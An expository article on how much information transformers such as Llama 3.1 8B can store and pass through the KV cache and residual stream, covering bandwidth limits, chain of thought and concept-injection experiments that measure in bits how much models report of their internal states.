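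The argument so far assumes that Bob's query points in exactly the same direction as one of the keys, which doesn't happen in trained models, so Chen and colleagues then consider a more realistic case. In the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B they examined, the average query and the average key point in roughly opposite directions, with cosine similarities between −0.58 and −0.73. If queries never align closely with keys, the exponent falls to about 0.6 times its former value for most of the models and texts they measured. An exponent of 20, for example, becomes 12, and e¹² is about 163,000 tokens, which is still more than Llama's context of 131,072. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that software can discard any tokens, although keeping a random sample works surprisingly well in practice. Chen and colleagues suggest that real caches may have other structure that makes them easier to compress.

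### Keeping the tokens instead

These bounds assume that Alice can choose any values, but in Llama the text determines every activation. With one bit for each of the 128 numbers in a value, Alice's table has 128 bits per token, while a token in Llama's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits. For n tokens, there are 2^(128·n) possible tables but fewer than 2^(17·n) texts, so almost none of the tables can occur in Llama. Software can therefore use far less memory than n·d suggests by keeping the text and recomputing the keys and values.

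The saving is enormous. At full context, the tokens take up about 280 kilobytes and the KV cache 17 gigabytes. But the list of tokens also grows in proportion to n. (So does the memory of KV-Direct, with which Qasim and colleagues replace the cache, because it saves a residual vector for every token.)

INDEX shows that this growth is unavoidable if the text can be anything. Alice now chooses a text, and Bob adds a question such as "Which token is at position 700?" A memory that always gives Bob the right answer needs log₂ V bits per token, as many as it takes to tell all the texts apart. The pigeonhole argument showed that some texts of 3,863 tokens must share a residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B. If that vector were the model's only memory, the model would answer each question the same way for two such texts, and it would be wrong about at least one text when asked about a position where they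 differ.

Allowing some errors raises the limit only slightly. If the model only has to name 90 per cent of the tokens correctly, the memory still needs 14.8 bits per token, and a residual vector would be full after about 4,400 tokens.

### How much a single step can take in

Even a model with its full cache has to bring everything it needs for the next token into one residual vector. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Lost in Transmission* that language models can do this accurately only for a small amount of information, which they call the effective bandwidth. They define a simplified model of a transformer, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), to find out which tasks this limit would make difficult.

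A BAPO splits the input into a prefix and a suffix. It produces its answer from the whole suffix and two limited sources of information about the prefix:

- a summary of a bits, which can't depend on the suffix because earlier positions in a transformer can't see later ones
- up to b tokens from the prefix, which an attention function selects with knowledge of the suffix.

Everything else is unlimited, including the computation that produces the summary and the answer. The BAPO must answer correctly wherever the input is split. Schnabel and colleagues call a task easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if the required values grow with the input.

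INDEX is one of the hardest tasks for a single message, but it is easy with access to stored tokens, because attention can fetch the one token needed. With b set to zero, the summary would have to contain all n bits.

MAJORITY, the problem of deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros, is hard. A summary can contain the number of ones so far, but that takes about log₂ n bits. Suppose that two prefixes of the same length with different numbers of ones had the same summary. Some suffix would then give one of them a majority of ones but not the other, and the BAPO couldn't tell them apart. Attending to a fixed number of tokens doesn't help, since the two prefixes can have the same tokens in those places.

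| Task | Question | Bandwidth that is enough | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDEX | Which number is at position i? | 1 token | easy |
| EQUALITY | Are two lists of bits identical? | 1 bit and 1 token | easy |
| MATCH2 | Do the last number and one other add up to zero? | 1 token | easy |
| MAJORITY | Are there more ones than zeros? | log₂ n bits, rounded up | hard |
| MATCH3 | Do the last number and two others add up to zero? | the whole prefix | hard |
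| REACHABILITY | Do the arrows in a list lead from one point to another? | the whole prefix | hard |

For the last two tasks, the best known solution is to pass on the whole prefix. Schnabel and colleagues prove that if a BAPO for MATCH3 can attend to only a fixed number of tokens, its summary must grow at least in proportion to n. They also prove that for REACHABILITY, the summary and the number of attended tokens can't both grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of arrows, and they suspect that the true requirement is higher.

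They tested these six tasks on larger and smaller versions of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The models had to answer without reasoning first, on 100 examples at each of four input sizes (6, 50, 100 and 200). Most models did well on the easy tasks at every size, though they had some trouble with MATCH2. On the hard tasks, accuracy was low or fell quickly as the inputs grew, and at size 200 no model did better than guessing.

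More realistic tasks gave a similar result. The models were much better at finding the one negative review in a set of hotel reviews, which resembles INDEX, than at judging whether most of the reviews were positive. They also had trouble tracing a variable through a series of assignments in a Python program, which is a form of REACHABILITY.

The width of the residual stream can't explain the failure on MAJORITY. The number of ones in a list of 200 entries takes only eight bits to store, and a single residual vector of Llama 3.1 8B holds 65,536 bits. An attention head can also compute the share of ones directly by attending equally to every entry, which a BAPO can't do by attending to a few tokens. However, the test was demanding because the longest lists had 101 entries of one kind and 100 of the other, so a model with a good estimate of the share would still have had to guess.

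Schnabel and colleagues don't know what causes the low bandwidth. They suggest that it may even help models generalize, at the cost of exact recall. Bandwidth also isn't the only source of errors. The models did poorly on one easy task, checking whether two sets written as rows of bits share a member. They did better when the same kind of question listed the members themselves, so they probably had trouble matching up positions.

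### Chain of thought

Models can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought). Schnabel and colleagues prove that a two-bit summary and three attended tokens are then enough to solve any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve. In their proof, the model simulates a simple computer by writing out its entire memory after every step. Each new token depends on only a few earlier ones, but the number of tokens can be impractically large.

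In the experiments, asking the models to think step by step in at most 250 words helped modestly on smaller inputs. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did extremely well on the hard tasks. They often used thousands of tokens, and sometimes more than 10,000.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that much of this length is unavoidable with a fixed bandwidth. MAJORITY, MATCH3 and REACHABILITY all require a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in proportion to input size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy fell substantially when the token budget was too small. Some hard tasks need fewer tokens. To follow a chain of pointers through a long list, a model needs only one token per link.

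Tomlinson and colleagues also found a loophole in the original definition. If the input appears twice in a row, one bit is enough for any problem, because every split leaves a full copy on one side and the BAPO can do unlimited computation on that side. When estimating how many tokens are enough, they close the loophole by requiring that a BAPO of the same kind could have computed the summary. The loophole doesn't weaken the lower bounds, but it means that a real model may be unable to solve a task that is easy for a BAPO.

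Chain of thought makes the stored text longer, which reduces how much each step has to take in. The model has to be able to read its earlier steps, so it still needs a memory that grows.

### A fixed vector in a growing context

A model that kept only one residual vector of Llama 3.1 8B would be a BAPO with a summary of at most 65,536 bits and no attention to the prefix. That would be more than enough for some tasks. One bit can track whether a text has had an even number of commas so far, and 17 bits can hold almost any count over a full context. In principle, such a model could solve MAJORITY, which the 2024 models failed with their whole cache available, but not INDEX, which those models solved easily.

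For INDEX, a residual vector has less space per token as the text gets longer, falling to half a bit at 131,072 tokens. At that length, a model with no other memory could name fewer than 5 per cent of the tokens in a random text, even with the best possible code. Ordinary English is more predictable, but the model would still lose some of the wording beyond the break-even length for English, roughly 16,600 to 33,300 tokens.

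## What can later steps read of earlier processing?

The main objection to comparing the full state with a single vector is that a real model can use many vectors. Llama 3.1 8B keeps its cache, and if someone asks it to describe its own processing, the answer takes many tokens. Each new token has its own residual vectors and can read a different part of the cache. Even if one vector is too small for the full state, a self-report could draw on hundreds of them in turn.

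vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reject the common idea that a language model has no persistent state between tokens. They describe the cache as a hidden state that lasts for the whole conversation.

The objection is right that later positions can read earlier processing. How far the objection holds depends on what the cache contains and how much of that a model can use.

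### The path-counting argument

The pseudonymous researcher Janus argued for such access in *How information flows through transformers*, a 2025 post on X. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, summarize the argument in a document they gave a model before asking about its internal states.

Janus treats the network as a grid, with layers as rows and token positions as columns. The residual stream carries information up through the layers at one position, and keys and values carry it to the right, from earlier positions to later ones. To reach a point n layers higher and m positions further on, information has to move up n times and right m times, in any order. The number of possible paths is

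C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! · n!)

where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. With one move up and two to the right, there are three paths, because the move up can come before, between or after the other two. A head that reads from two positions back in one go counts as two moves to the right.

In Llama 3.1 8B, there are 31 moves up between the first attention step and the last. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", "chicken" is six positions before "it", so there are C(37, 31), or 2.3 million, paths between them. There are about 10⁵⁹ paths between the first and last tokens of a 1,000-token text.

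Janus concludes that language models could in principle introspect. The news site Transformer summarizes the argument in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, writing that the architecture theoretically gives models access to their earlier internal states.

The architecture allows later steps to read earlier processing. The key and value that layer 20 produces at "it" depend on what layers 1 to 19 computed there, and layer 20 can read them at every later position, even if the result of that computation never affected a word of the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues confirmed that models use this route. They altered activations only while the model was building its cache for earlier text, and its later predictions still changed.

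### Why more paths don't add capacity

The number of paths is a poor measure of how much information they can carry, because all 10⁵⁹ paths end in the same residual vector, which holds at most 65,536 bits.

The paths also all start from the same keys and values, because information can leave a token's position only through these or through the choice of the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's keys and values total 65,536 numbers over all 32 layers, half as many as the residual vectors at that position contain. Because the model uses grouped-query attention, the values that carry content to other positions have only 1,024 numbers in each layer, a quarter of the stream's width. Extra paths through the same vectors can make transmission more reliable, since one head may copy something that another has missed, but they combine the same numbers in different ways and don't increase how much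 information can be sent.

A longer text adds paths through the model but no layers. If layer 28 of a 32-layer model computes something at one position, later positions have at most four layers to turn it into a word.

A better measure of influence gives each path a weight. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) proves an upper limit on how much a small change to token i can affect the last vector of a text with n tokens:

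sensitivity to token i ≤ K · A(n, i)

Here K depends on the network's weights, and A is the product of the attention matrices of all the layers. A(n, i) therefore adds up the attention along every path from token i to the last position. If each row of these matrices sums to 1, as attention weights do, each row of A also sums to 1, so on this measure additional paths split a fixed total into smaller shares.

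The number of paths may still help explain which tokens have the most influence. Early tokens have many more paths to the end than late ones, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) calls the disadvantage of late tokens the "runway problem" because the network has fewer opportunities to refine them. Barbero and colleagues found a matching asymmetry in Gemini 1.5. They asked it for the first digit of a zero followed by many ones, or the last digit of many ones followed by a zero. The model did much better on the first task, and at about 300 digits it began to answer "one" on the second.

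However, performance improved when the prompt included a hint to check carefully or when ones and zeros alternated. Neither change affects the number of paths much, so the content of the text must matter too.

### What the cache leaves out

In Llama 3.1 8B, the key-value cache contains a twelfth of the per-token activations, not counting attention weights. Information about the rest reaches later positions only through its effects on the keys and values.

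| Activations at one position | Numbers | In the cache? | What later positions can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors | 131,072 | no | the parts that keys and values preserve |
| Queries | 131,072 | no | only their effect on what attention fetched |
| Keys and values | 65,536 | yes | averages of values, weighted by how well keys match |
| MLP activations | 458,752 | no | the MLP's output, through the keys and values of higher layers |
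| Attention weights | 1,024 per token attended to | no | only their effect on what attention fetched |

Suppose a user asks which word a particular head in layer 20 attended to at "it". The cache contains the keys at "chicken" and "road", but not the query at "it" that the head compared with them. A later position would have to reconstruct that query from the keys and values at "it" and then repeat the comparison. It could much more easily read the result, such as a pattern at "it" that marks the pronoun as referring to the chicken. A model could therefore correctly report what "it" refers to without access to how the network determined this.

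A later step cannot read even the cached numbers one by one, because a head that splits its weight between "chicken" and "road" returns only a weighted average of their values. The many-token objection is strongest here, because the model can read those values separately over several steps. The next token's query can pick out "chicken" alone, and the following token's query can pick out "road".

More steps don't help with the output of layer 32, though, which still reaches later positions only through the chosen token.

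### The cost of a literal report

Every part of a self-report also has to leave the model as tokens. The 32 residual vectors at "it" contain 131,072 numbers of 16 bits each. To spell them out without compression, Llama 3.1 8B would need

(131,072 × 16) / log₂ 128,256 ≈ 124,000 tokens

This is nearly the whole context window of 131,072 tokens, for a single word of the prompt. This count assumes a perfectly dense code, in which every vocabulary entry stands for a different string of bits and the output looks like gibberish. At the 3.9 bits per token of ordinary English, the report would take more than 530,000 tokens. Including the queries, keys, values and MLP activations at "it" would bring the total to about 742,000 tokens even in the dense code, or nearly six context windows.

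The report also could never catch up with the processing. At every step, the model computes 2.1 million bits of residual vectors and outputs 17 bits. Describing the vectors for one token therefore takes about 124,000 tokens, and each of those produces another 32 residual vectors to describe.

These figures are for the raw count. A reader who has the weights can reproduce the full computation from the eight tokens of the unfinished sentence, so those tokens are already a complete report of it. But repeating them would be useless as a self-report, because the model can do so without examining its own processing and the reader already has the prompt.

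Useful reports are somewhere in between. For example, a report could list which of the eight tokens received the most weight from each of the 1,024 heads at "it". At three bits per head, the list takes 3,072 bits, or 181 tokens in the dense code. At the end of a 1,000-token text, the same kind of list takes about 600 tokens. The output channel is wide enough for such a selective report, but getting the information is harder because the attention weights aren't in the cache.

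### What the model writes and what it reads

A model may not have learned to read everything that a later position can read in principle. Wu and Shomali (2026) measured this difference directly in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*. In one task, they gave the model a few lines such as "Box F has the needle", followed by an instruction to swap the contents of boxes F and B, and then asked what Box F contained.

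The swap instruction names two boxes but no items. The model processes it after the lines about the items, however, so its keys and values may contain information about them. To find out, Wu and Shomali split the model into a writer and a reader:

1. The unmodified model processes the whole text and fills the cache.
2. The same model answers the question, but a mask prevents it from attending to any line except the swap instruction.
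3. In a second version of the test, the answering model has a small set of additional weights, which the researchers train on this task. These weights act only at the question and the answer, so they can't change what is in the cache.

Without training, Llama 3.1 8B never named the right item in 32 sets of boxes, but training raised its accuracy to between 88 and 97 per cent. The information was therefore already in the unmodified cache. Practice at the task doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained on the same examples with nothing hidden reached at most 25 per cent once the mask was on.

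The cache at the instruction did not let the reader recover everything that the model had read by then. Wu and Shomali also used short programs that assign numbers to four variables and then perform an operation such as a = b + 1. After training, the reader could recover information about a and b from that line's keys and values, but its answers about the two variables that the line didn't mention stayed at chance. By the injectivity theorem, the residual vectors at the end of the line almost certainly identify the whole text up to that point, including all four numbers. The information about the other two numbers is therefore present in Shannon's sense, but this reader couldn't use it.

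The untrained model does use the cached record, but to find which number to read from the visible text. In one example, b is 18, c is 20 and the operation is a = b + 1, so a should be 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the keys and values of the operation line with those from a program that had the same numbers but the operation a = c + 1. Although the text still had a = b + 1, the untrained model now gave the answer for c + 1 (here, 21) in 64 per cent of such cases, compared with 1 per cent without the replacement. These answers disappeared when the mask also hid the line "c = 20", which shows that the model had taken the number from that line.

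In Llama 3.1 8B, most of this record is in layers 12 to 15 at a single token, the name of the variable that the operation reads. Overwriting the keys and values there reduced the untrained model's accuracy from 99 to 24 per cent. The trained readers got the number from the same place. When all four assignments were hidden and the operation line came from a program in which b was 22, the trained readers answered 23 about half the time, compared with 12 per cent of the time for the untrained model.

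Wu and Shomali acknowledge that the trained readers' additional weights may be performing a new calculation on the cached record rather than only looking up a stored number, and they had no control to rule this out. The readers also generalized poorly. Those trained on numbers from 10 to 25 got only 3 to 17 per cent right on numbers from 30 to 45, and one trained on three box operations failed every time on a fourth. Training also made the readers worse at ordinary use of the cache. When nothing was hidden, their accuracy on new programs fell by 2 to 17 percentage points.

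The untrained model does sometimes use cached content. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Wu and Shomali hid everything but the answer choices from the reader. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 60 per cent, compared with 64 per cent with everything visible. The score was only 30 per cent when the writer had read a question from another subject, so the model must have been reading information about the real question from the keys and values of the choices. The contrast may arise because ordinary text often requires a model to judge how well a phrase fits what came before it, but rarely to recover a number from a line that doesn't state it.

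### Information from tokens that have left the cache

In normal use, the cache keeps the keys and values for every earlier token, so a correct answer could come from the original token's entry or from a trace of the token at a later position. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, separated the two by keeping only the 512 most recent positions. When a new token arrived, the software deleted the oldest keys and values but did not recompute the others, which could still contain information from deleted tokens.

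In principle, such information can travel a long way. Each layer can carry it across at most W − 1 positions, where W is the size of the window, so L layers can carry it across

L · (W − 1)

positions. For Llama 3.1 8B with a window of 512, this is 16,352 tokens. Like the path count, the formula gives only the possible reach. To see what survives in practice, DeLise and Cromelin put a one-token secret code into a text, followed it with irrelevant filler and asked for the code at the end. They compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

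Llama 3.1 8B still chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials after it could no longer access the code's own keys and values. Mistral 7B reached 97 per cent, and Muse Glimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion weights, reached 100 per cent. Two small Qwen models reached 32 and 47 per cent. When the software instead recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens of text, accuracy was close to chance. The remaining keys and values, which belonged to filler and to the question, must therefore have contained information about the code.

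In Llama, this information soon became harder to use. In a version with a longer introduction to the code, accuracy fell from 79 per cent just after the code became inaccessible to 56 per cent eight tokens later. Mistral and Glimmer were still at 89 and 96 per cent by then. Both normally use sliding windows, so they may have learned to pass information along during training, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Deleting the start of a text can also destabilize a model that hasn't been trained for it, so Llama's decline may not be entirely due to lost information.

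In a harder test, the models first read that the secret code would be whatever followed a certain marker, such as "<Q3>". They then read up to 1,024 tokens of filler, the marker and code, and enough further filler to push the code out of the cache. When at least 512 tokens separated the announcement from the marker, Glimmer averaged 63 per cent and Mistral 40 per cent, while Llama and the Qwen models were close to chance.

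Information travelled less far in these experiments than it may seem. Even when the code was 256 tokens outside the final window, a single step from the code to a filler token was enough, because the model had processed half of the remaining positions while it could still attend to the code directly. Only the trials with a long gap before the marker required a relay, since the announcement had left the cache when the model reached the marker.

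The amount of information was also small. Choosing correctly among four answers takes two bits, and 63 per cent accuracy corresponds to about half a bit if the errors are spread evenly. By comparison, a 512-token cache in Llama 3.1 8B can hold 537 million bits. DeLise and Cromelin note that a wrong answer doesn't prove the information is gone, since the cache may contain it in a form the model can't use for that question. A correct answer shows only that enough information survived to identify the code, which may be too little to reconstruct the deleted text.

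## How much do models report in experiments?

A model that recovers a secret code from its cache is still reporting something that the text once contained. Self-reports are generally hard to test because the tokens determine every activation. If a model says that Paris came to mind while it read a question about France, it may have retrieved this from its stored keys and values or guessed it from the question.

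Concept injection distinguishes between these two possibilities. Researchers add a pattern of activations to the residual stream, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model about the pattern. The text contains no trace of the pattern, so if the model's answers vary with the pattern, they must depend on the altered activations. Because the researchers choose the pattern from a known list, they can work out how many bits an answer conveys.

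### Naming an injected word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced this test with Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey made a concept vector by recording the activations just before the model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the concept vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

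A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. The order matters because injecting a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it detects the injection, and a model that has just said it for no apparent reason can infer from its own output that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

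Success peaked when the injection was about two-thirds of the way up the network. After injections at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the word without reporting anything unusual. Lindsey injected each concept vector at the layer it came from, so the peak also depends on where the model represents such concepts well.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model uses its earlier states without being told to look for an injection. Lindsey made the model's reply begin with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" at positions before the reply, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the answer must have depended on activations from before the word appeared.

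This effect was strongest just past the halfway point of Opus 4.1's layers, and the layer that worked best in the main experiment had no effect here. Lindsey suggests that models have several narrow mechanisms, each for one kind of question. The experiments gave no evidence of a single mechanism that represents all of a model's "thoughts" and can answer any question about them. A usable, complete self-representation would require such a mechanism.

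### Bits recovered from the cache

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continued while the model was answering. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped it earlier, so that the model could learn about it only through the cache. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers:

1. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model built its cache for a user's message and a fixed reply.
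2. They stopped the injection and added a second message that asked about it.
3. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token.

The text was identical with and without an injection. Under the main framing, the prompt told the model that the researcher injects concepts into its activations. With this prompt alone, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also included the document with Janus's path-counting argument and the abstract of Lindsey's paper, an injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. If half of all trials contain an injection, a yes-or-no answer at these latter rates conveys 0.21 bits out of a possible 1.

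The team also tested whether the model had information about which concept they had injected. The nine possible concepts were cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. The prompt listed these in shuffled order, and the model had to answer with a number. The team measured mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the answer. With nine equally likely concepts, it can't exceed log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Under the main framing, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document about information flow. They tried 24 prompts, combining four framings with six choices of background text. Every prompt gave at least 0.52 bits, and the best gave 1.66, or 52 per cent of the maximum. The best prompt used poetic language about concepts that "echo" and included a passage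 on the history of introspection in human psychology.

These figures describe layer 62, not the answer a user would see. The team used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual vector of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Signs of the injection first appeared at about layer 48. They were strongest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent, and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the concept rose and fell in a similar way. The 1.66 bits therefore measure what the model had read from its cache by layer 62, and less than that reached its output.

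The model also identified some concepts far better than others. In the 1.05-bit condition, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.7 per cent when that was the right answer, and "truth" 95.6 per cent when that was. But it also favoured these two answers when most of the other concepts were correct, and it gave "cats" and "bread" less than half a per cent each when they were correct. The score comes from a few coarse distinctions, not from a slight ability to recognize all nine concepts.

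Models could also give information about an injected concept without reliably detecting the injection. With the prompts that yielded the most information about the concept, their yes-or-no answers about whether an injection had occurred were no better than chance.

### How the number of options limits the result

A nine-way test can't measure more than 3.17 bits, however much the model can access. The 52 per cent is a share of what this test could reveal, not the share of its internal state that the model can report. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model could tell apart a thousand concepts, or a million. The test also leaves out everything the researchers didn't alter, such as which tokens a particular head attended to.

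Other studies tested whether models could locate an injection rather than identify its content. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a concept into one of ten sentences. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B picked out the right sentence with up to 88 per cent accuracy when the injection was in an early layer, but accuracy fell to chance for later layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the residual vector at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model for that token's label, or "none" if there was no change.

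Accuracy can be converted into bits. If n options are equally likely and the error rate is e, an answer conveys at least

log₂ n − H(e) − e · log₂(n − 1) bits

where H(e) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. The table uses this formula for the location tests. For Lindsey's test, it assumes that a correct name identifies one of the 50 words and that the other 80 per cent of replies convey nothing, which gives 0.2 × log₂ 50.

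| Study | Model | What the answer had to convey | Maximum (bits) | Conveyed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | which of 50 words | 5.64 | about 1.1 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | injection or none | 1 | 0.21 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | which of nine concepts (read at layer 62) | 3.17 | 0.52 to 1.66 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | which of ten sentences | 3.32 | at least 2.4 at best |
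| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | which of ten tokens | 3.32 | at least 0.17 to 1.6 |

None of the tests could have detected more than six bits, while a residual vector of Llama 3.1 8B carried almost 5,000 bits in the cramming experiments. The results therefore show that some information about internal states reaches the models' reports, but they can't show the maximum amount that could.

The range in the last row comes only from the labels Llama had to use in its answer. It found the right token in 72 per cent of trials when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, but in 27 per cent when they were number words in shuffled order. With shuffled digits, it also reported a change in 87 per cent of trials that had none. Even the better figures overstate how accurate the models are in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately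 in earlier trials.

### How many directions a model can control

Injection tests cover only the patterns that researchers add. Li, Xiong and colleagues (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025) instead tried to find out how many directions in a model's ordinary activations the model can monitor or control. They used short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged the residual vectors over its tokens, measured how far the average pointed in a chosen direction, and labelled the sentence 1 if the result was above the median and 0 if it was below.

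The model saw a series of labelled sentences and then did one of two tasks. In the reporting task, it had to give the label of a new sentence. In the control task, it had to shift its activations towards a given label, either by writing a suitable sentence or while processing one the researchers supplied.

One of the directions separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variation between sentences they account for. Llama 3.1 8B learned to report the moral direction best, and it reported high-ranking components better than low-ranking ones. For control, Li and colleagues calculated

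control precision = effect on the target direction / average effect on all directions

A precision above 1 means the model moved its activations along the target direction more than along the average direction. Precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512, so the researchers estimate that the "controllable space" has between 32 and 128 dimensions. That is about 1 to 3 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions of a residual vector.

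The estimate applies only to control. Li and colleagues also conclude that the reportable space is much smaller than the full one, but they give no number for it. The gap between the estimate and 4,096 is also partly due to sample size. They computed the components from 600 sentences, and 600 points can vary in at most 599 directions, so even a model with perfect control would have scored far below 4,096.

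Models may be able to produce these reporting results without access to their activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of each sentence's tokens, which contain nothing computed by the layers. Given the same number of examples as the model, the classifier predicted the labels for the first principal component at least as well. They also created an arbitrary direction by shuffling the moral labels before fitting a classifier to the model's activations. The model was about as accurate on this direction as it would have been if it had always given the more common label.

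Here a model can learn the labels by noticing what the sentences have in common, a problem that injection avoids. Singh and colleagues point out that the same problem affects control, since a model that can write a moral sentence on request will also produce the activations that go with one. That doesn't explain the effects in trials where the researchers supplied the sentence, but those effects were much smaller.

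### What detection consists of

An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. Hahami and colleagues found that this explains all of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at yes-or-no detection, though not its ability to find the altered sentence. Other models passed stricter checks. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and injections didn't make it say yes more often. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main framing, injections changed answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but changed answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on answers to the question about injection.

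Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B odder questions. At one injection layer and strength where the model often reported injected thoughts, in 29 per cent of trials it also said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a bias towards saying yes explains only part of the result at that setting.

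Lederman and Mahowald mainly claim that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it named "apple" in 75 per cent of cases, whatever the injected concept was. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". Correct names tended to come later in Qwen's replies than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often after injections in the middle and later layers.

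On this account, the detection itself conveys at most one bit. The name comes from the injected vector's continuing influence on the model's word choice, so the 1.1 bits in Lindsey's test would mostly measure that influence.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that this can't explain their nine-way test. The injection had already stopped, and the answer was a number in a shuffled list, so a tendency to say "programming" would not produce the right digit. A signal that only indicated something unusual couldn't select one concept out of nine either. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the cache retains information about the concept, but argue that an effect can persist without the model recognizing it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede this and claim only that later processing reads the persisting pattern, which is enough for counting bits.

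*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. The researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that break down an MLP's activity into more interpretable features. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to injections in particular directions and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the top-ranked gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The model could still name the concept in 46 per cent of trials, down from 58 per cent, if its reply began with a claim to have detected one.

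This supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection and naming. Detection also peaked when the injection was in the middle layers, while naming improved with injection closer to the top. Lindsey required both, which may be why success in Claude peaked about two-thirds of the way up.

The gates also mean that a low detection rate can reflect how a model has learned to answer. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the residual stream that makes the model refuse requests. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. If half the trials contain an injection, the information each answer gives about whether there was an injection rises from 0.06 to 0.28 bits. In a separate test, adding a single trained vector to the output of one MLP raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that were not in the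 vector's training data.

Singh and colleagues doubt that passing an injection test shows self-monitoring, though they don't dispute that it requires access to internal states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length, and it would be right without representing anything else about its state. To test for this kind of general sensitivity, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt said, for example, "You are obsessed with X." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third option, Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

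Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a strange prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses a strange prompt with an injection may have access to its state but not know what caused it. Their own results fit this reading. Given the document on information flow, Qwen 32B detected the injection with 84 per cent accuracy when they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights, and with 70 per cent accuracy when they described the method correctly. They haven't tested whether the signal they found can distinguish injections from manipulations of the text.

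Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their controls also weigh against the simplest form of Singh and colleagues' explanation. When the concept word appeared in the text without an injection, the models rarely picked its position, and with random vectors of the same size they did no better than chance.

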